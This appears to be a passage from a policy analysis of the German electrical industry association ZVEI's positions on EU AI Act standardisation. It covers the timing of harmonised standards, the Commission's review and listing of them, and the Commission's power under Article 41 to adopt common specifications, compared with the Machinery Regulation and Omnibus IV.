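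Another weakness of ZVEI's demand for a link is that the start date of a binding law would depend on standards that ZVEI itself insists must remain voluntary. The law also allows companies to comply by other means. With such a link, companies that take part in JTC 21 could gain time from a delay in their own committee. There is no evidence that any of them has slowed the work for this reason, but a fixed date removes the incentive.

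Fixed dates also give companies something to plan around, which ZVEI itself considers essential. Under ZVEI's formula, nobody would know the deadline until the standards appeared. But a company that starts before a standard exists may have to redesign its product if the standard differs from what it expected, and doing the work twice is hardest for small companies.

ZVEI cites a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in additional compliance costs for one high-risk product. The same paper gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for companies that can use existing systems such as risk management. ZVEI believes the true costs are higher, but the lower range is probably the better starting point for the many ZVEI members that have such systems.

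### Why a finished standard may still wait

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no special legal effect until the Commission lists it. ZVEI traces the difficulties with listing to the *James Elliott* judgment, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. According to ZVEI's *Position zur Listung von harmonisierten Normen und Information zum Stand der Technik* (March 2026), the Commission has since treated standards almost like legislation and checked them accordingly.

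The main check is the HAS assessment, in which consultants under contract to the Commission examine whether a standard meets the Commission's request and complies with the law. In its December 2025 paper, ZVEI cites an evaluation of the Standardisation Regulation that found negative assessments for more than two thirds of draft standards between 2018 and 2022. The evaluation also found that the whole process took more than six years. Drafting took about three years, and formal steps such as adopting the request, submitting the standard and listing it took another three, including about a year for listing.

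ZVEI blames the assessments mainly on formal and legal criteria that override technical judgement. The failure rate does not establish this, because consultants would also reject many drafts if the drafts did not meet the law's requirements. For example, the Commission reviewed JTC 21's cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and found that it needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite.

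ZVEI wants consultants to join the work early. For the AI standards, the Commission had already confirmed in November 2025, a few weeks before ZVEI's paper, that the HAS assessment would come before the enquiry. ZVEI also wants the same consultant to stay with a standard throughout, since a replacement may interpret the request differently. Both are practical improvements, but ZVEI also wants to confine consultants to the "strategic objectives" of the request. This is riskier, because a standard can pursue the right objective and still contain requirements too vague for an authority to enforce.

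ZVEI also argues that the HAS system was a response to a judgment about construction, where standards are compulsory, and so may not suit electrical products, where they are voluntary. But ZVEI says in its March 2026 paper that the Court relied essentially on the legal effect of the presumption of conformity. Listed AI standards have the same effect, so if ZVEI's account is correct, the judgment is hard to confine to construction.

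EN 18286 took less time than the averages suggest. It was listed in October 2026, about three years and five months after the Commission's request and three months after the standard's adoption in July. The six-year average includes preparation of the request, so the periods are not exactly comparable. Drafting this standard took far longer than the Commission's final review, but a single standard is little evidence about the others.

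### Publishing unlisted standards for information

ZVEI's March 2026 paper, which concerns EU product law in general and does not mention AI, proposes a way to use finished standards while they await the Commission's review. The Commission would publish the reference of each harmonised standard when the standards bodies submit it, either on its website or in the C series of the Official Journal, which contains information and notices. The presumption of conformity would still require a full review and a listing in the L series, which contains legislation.

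ZVEI is mainly concerned that many listed standards are technically out of date. A manufacturer that follows one may also have to show that its product meets the current state of the art, and has to find out for itself which newer standards reflect the state of the art. Some trade associations already publish lists of these newer standards, but ZVEI fears that separate lists will lead to inconsistent practice. It also expects that standards published only for information would not become part of EU law, which would avoid disputes about copyright and free access.

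An AI provider would learn from such a public notice that a text was finished and likely to matter. The provider, its notified body and the market surveillance authority could all work from the same document. For EN 18286, official notice would have come about eleven weeks earlier at most, and CEN-CENELEC had already announced the standard. The benefit would be greater for a standard that spent a year in review.

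After the notice, a provider that followed the standard would still have to prove that it met the Act, and the Commission might later refuse to list the text or list it only in part. The notice by itself would not allow a manufacturer to avoid a notified body either. If legislators also accepted ZVEI's separate demand to detach Module A from listing, the notice would have that legal effect, even though it is meant purely as information.

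The proposal could become more useful for AI once JTC 21 starts revising its standards. If the committee skipped the formal vote on a standard, it will address the enquiry comments in a second version, which may be finished while the Commission still lists the first. Providers would then have to choose between the older version, which carries the presumption of conformity, and the newer one, which better reflects current practice.

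## Common specifications written by the Commission

If the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard, the Commission can write a common specification instead. It adopts the specification as an implementing act, a legal act that fills in the details of an EU law. ZVEI first wanted this power removed from the AI Act but now accepts it as a last resort.

### When the Commission may act

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 41*, allows a common specification only if the Commission has already requested a harmonised standard and one of four problems has occurred:

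- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards pay too little attention to fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no listed standard that covers the requirements in question, and no prospect of one being listed "within a reasonable period". Article 41 does not define that period.

JTC 21 missed its deadline of 31 August 2025, so one of the four problems has already occurred. It is harder to say whether the rest of the test is met. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, and as long as that seems realistic, the Commission would struggle to argue that no listing is expected soon. The listing of EN 18286 does not prevent the Commission from writing common specifications, because that standard concerns quality management under Article 17. Article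 41 covers only the requirements for high-risk systems themselves and the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models, so the Commission could not have used it to write a specification for quality management.

The Commission can't use the fundamental rights ground for a requirement that a listed standard already covers. If it has listed a standard on data quality, for example, it would have to withdraw or restrict that listing before using Article 41 to add stricter rules on discrimination for the same requirement.

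Before drafting a specification, the Commission must tell the member states' committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions fulfilled. It must also consult the Act's advisory forum, a body of stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia. The member states then vote on the draft under the examination procedure, and a large enough majority can block it.

A provider that follows a common specification is presumed to conform to the requirements that specification covers. A provider that chooses another solution must justify it and show that it meets the Act's requirements at least as well. The Commission's text therefore becomes the benchmark even for companies that don't use it, which makes it less optional in practice than its legal form suggests. If the Commission later lists a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the specification.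 A member state that finds a specification inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may then amend the text.

The 2026 amendment left Article 41 unchanged, but it lets common specifications support a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation, as listed AI standards can, until that regulation has AI standards or specifications of its own.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specification for AI. The amendment's recitals list this delay among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules and call on the Commission to have such support ready in good time.

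### How ZVEI's position changed

In August 2021, ZVEI proposed deleting Article 41. It argued that common specifications were often not an adequate alternative to harmonised standards because not all relevant interest groups take part in writing the specifications. It also feared that they would create a second framework alongside the existing international, European and national standards.

Without common specifications, some of ZVEI's own members would have needed a notified body when a harmonised standard was missing. These manufacturers can self-assess only on the basis of standards, and would have had no substitute for the missing one.

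By June 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, ZVEI had narrowed its objection to compulsory compliance with common specifications, which the negotiating texts then envisaged for fundamental rights. It wanted standards from the recognised bodies to remain the norm and their use to remain voluntary. The final Act largely meets this objection, since providers may depart from a specification if they can justify their own solution.

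In August 2025, ZVEI accepted common specifications as "a fall-back solution, limited to health and safety aspects". It was commenting on Omnibus IV, a package of amendments to other product laws, but wanted clear rules on developing, using and withdrawing specifications in all relevant legislation. It also wanted harmonised standards based on international ones to take precedence whenever available. It cited EN IEC 63000, a standard used under the EU's restrictions on hazardous substances in electrical equipment, as an example.

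ZVEI's *Follow-Up Position on the Omnibus IV Proposals*, from late 2025, gives the highest priority to digital instructions and safety information. Its only request on common specifications is for "robust safeguards", in a single clause of the conclusion.

ZVEI stated its position most fully on 11 December 2025, in its response to the consultation on the Standardisation Regulation. It said common specifications should follow the same principles as harmonised standards, including consensus and openness to all stakeholders, and that standards should replace them as soon as they are available. ZVEI no longer mentions limiting common specifications to health and safety, and does not explain why.

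ZVEI also wants common specifications to undergo the same assessments as harmonised standards. This is surprising because ZVEI criticises the HAS assessment. Without reform, the assessment could delay common specifications just as standards have been delayed, although companies need these substitutes quickly.

ZVEI's *Single Market for Goods 2.0*, an April 2026 paper on the planned European Product Act, does not discuss common specifications, but it asks for the Standardisation Regulation to remain a separate law. It also demands that the use of Module A no longer depend on the listing of harmonised standards, which would leave manufacturers with less need for a Commission specification.

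### The Machinery Regulation as a model

ZVEI's strongest criticism, aimed at Omnibus IV and not the AI Act, is that the Commission has given itself a "blanket check" to act without clear criteria. The Commission proposed Omnibus IV in May 2025, partly to let manufacturers provide documents digitally and partly to extend common specifications to more product laws. Ten laws already provided for them and Omnibus IV would add sixteen, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Kommerskollegium, the Swedish National Board of Trade. The additions include the rules on radio equipment and hazardous substances, which matter greatly to electrical manufacturers.

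The AI Act was not part of the package, but ZVEI asked for it to be included because companies could fulfil the Act's documentation duties digitally.

ZVEI recommends Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation as a model for common specifications. *IV. Omnibuspaket* (2025), by the German occupational safety commission KAN, compares that article with the European Commission's proposal. The table combines KAN's comparison with the text of Article 41 of the AI Act.

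| Condition | AI Act, Article 41 | Machinery Regulation, Article 20 | Omnibus IV, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior request to the standards bodies | Required | Required | Not required |
| Grounds for acting | No standard, late standard, standard that does not comply with the request, or too little attention to fundamental rights | No standard, late standard, or standard that does not comply with the request | Lack of harmonised standards, or an urgent concern about non-compliant products |
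| Consultation | Advisory forum | Relevant bodies and Commission expert groups | No equivalent provision |
| Member states' role | Examination procedure | Examination procedure | Advisory procedure |
| Arrival of a listed standard | Commission repeals the overlapping parts | Repeal mechanism | No repeal mechanism |

Article 41 is therefore close to the model that ZVEI recommends. The main difference is that Article 41 adds a ground for fundamental rights. Since ZVEI accepts Article 20, it has little reason to reject Article 41 as a whole, and it no longer asks for the article's deletion in its recent papers.

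The criticism of Omnibus IV is better founded. Under the proposal, the Commission could write a specification without first giving the standards bodies a chance to develop a standard. It could also act on urgency alone, which KAN rejects as a ground because it has no verifiable criteria. Under the advisory procedure, the Commission must consider the member states' opinion but can adopt the specification against it.

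### How the dispute over Omnibus IV developed

The Council of the EU's *Revised consolidated initial comments* (2025) show that several governments shared these concerns. In June 2025, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Slovakia favoured the approach of the Machinery Regulation or the new toy safety rules. Lithuania questioned the urgency ground and wanted any such request to come from member states or businesses. It also noted that the Commission had taken its framework from the Medical Devices Regulation, and asked whether the Commission would now change the machinery and toy rules to match.

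The Council wanted to align the provisions with Article 14 of the Toy Safety Regulation and use common specifications only as a fallback, according to a press release reposted in *Chapter News*, from the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York. Slovakia had preferred the toy rules because they let the Commission use common specifications only in exceptional cases and under stricter conditions.

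Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026) reports that, under the deal, common specifications are a fallback when harmonised standards are unavailable or insufficient. Both institutions still had to approve the agreement formally.

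This outcome moves towards ZVEI's position, at least in principle. But the Commission could use the word "insufficient" to justify many interventions, so the value of the concession depends on whether the Commission must first request a standard and on who decides that the result is inadequate.

Omnibus IV can also affect AI products indirectly. For example, a manufacturer of radio equipment with a high-risk AI component may have to deal with one common specification for the equipment under product law and another for the AI under Article 41. Consistent conditions in both laws would make it easier to predict when the Commission might adopt such specifications.

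### What a limit to health and safety would mean

ZVEI proposed the health-and-safety limit for laws that deal mostly with physical products. It would work badly in the AI Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights through the same technical requirements. For example, a system that detects skin cancer may miss tumours on dark skin because its training data contained too few images of them. This is a medical risk and may also be discrimination, and a specification on representative data would address both. The limit would allow that specification as a way to reduce the medical risk but forbid it as a way to prevent discrimination, which would make little sense.

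The limit would probably rule out a common specification for a recruitment tool, because the main danger is unfair treatment of applicants. The tool's provider would then have no official substitute if the standard on data quality never arrived.

The limit could also hurt manufacturers who can self-assess only if all the AI requirements are covered. If the Commission could specify only the parts related to safety, a gap on fundamental rights would remain, and these manufacturers would still need a notified body.

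ZVEI's caution may stem from a concern in its 2023 paper that a general fundamental rights assessment would be difficult in industry because companies could not foresee how extensive the requirements might be. That concern is reasonable for the maker of a robot component, but a precise specification would reduce the uncertainty. Deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable is also partly a political judgement, and the Commission, acting under the control of member states, arguably has a better claim to make it than a committee of technical experts.

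### Participation and scarce experts

ZVEI's objection about participation still applies under Article 41. Members of the advisory forum can advise on the text, but they do not draft it or vote on it. A company can send an expert to a standards committee to argue over individual clauses, but it has no comparable right when the Commission writes a specification.

KAN, which brings together employers, employees, public authorities and accident insurers, goes further than ZVEI. It considers even the Machinery Regulation's consultation rules inadequate and wants outside experts, employers, trade unions and occupational safety specialists involved early. It also asks the Commission to publish drafts for comment for twelve weeks instead of the usual four. ZVEI calls for inclusiveness in general terms but accepts Article 20 as a blueprint without asking for such additions.

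Consensus is harder to apply to common specifications. The Commission may need one because the experts have failed to agree in time. If every specification required the same consensus as a standard, the fallback could fail for the same reason. Published drafts, a proper comment period and written answers to objections would be more realistic safeguards. Even JTC 21 may now publish a standard before it has dealt with every comment.

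*Revision der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012 zur europäischen Normung* (2025), a position paper from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), warns that common specifications would tie up experts who are already scarce. If the Commission recruited the people finishing JTC 21's drafts, it could delay the AI standards further.

BDI proposes that the standards bodies supply the stopgap themselves by publishing technical specifications or a new type of document called European Agile Specifications. Either would temporarily give a presumption of conformity, which would require legislators to amend the Standardisation Regulation and the NLF. ZVEI also wants faster procedures within the standards bodies, but it does not ask for interim documents with this legal effect.

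BDI's proposal would keep the experts in one place, but it would not help if the standards bodies caused the delay. BDI also accepts common specifications in limited cases and is more specific than ZVEI about the conditions. It wants a time limit on each specification and a public explanation from the Commission of what went wrong with the standard.

### International alignment and the transition to a standard

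BDI and ZVEI worry that the Commission's specifications will diverge from international standards. An exporter might then have to design and document the same product differently for Europe and other markets. Kommerskollegium adds a legal concern, because World Trade Organization rules require technical regulations to build on international standards where relevant.

This argument is weaker than usual for AI. JTC 21 is writing its own European standard for risk management, so a common specification on that subject would replace a European text anyway. The argument is stronger for logging, where JTC 21 relies on an ISO-led project.

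Kommerskollegium reported in 2025 that the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for listing since March 2024, because of a dispute over copyright and free access. If the dispute continues, an AI standard based on an ISO text could be technically complete but remain unlisted. The Commission might then turn to a common specification, but copying the ISO text into it would raise the same copyright question.

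The repeal rule in Article 41 largely addresses ZVEI's fear of a permanent parallel system. But if the new standard differs from the specification, companies that have already built their products around the specification lose the presumption of conformity unless they adapt. ZVEI wants standards to supersede specifications "as soon as" they are available, which is hard to reconcile with its call for transition periods of up to 48 months. Article 41 provides no transition period, so the Commission would have to set one when it repeals the specification.

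### The case for having a fallback

The Commission argues that companies need legal certainty and a practical way to prove compliance when harmonised standards are missing. Kommerskollegium wants standards to remain the primary instrument but accepts that the problem is real, noting that companies without a standard often face expensive third-party assessments and slower market access.

ZVEI makes nearly the same complaint about the AI Act. Because the deadlines are now fixed, an important standard may still be missing when the rules begin to apply. A common specification would then let some manufacturers avoid using a notified body, and give other providers a presumption of conformity that Commission guidance cannot give.

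This is a good reason to keep the power, but it does not show that the Commission would work faster than JTC 21. Its drafters would face the same technical questions about accuracy, bias and human oversight, and would still have to consult the forum and obtain the member states' opinion. If the Commission waits until late 2027 to start, providers of Annex III systems will have to comply before they see the specification.
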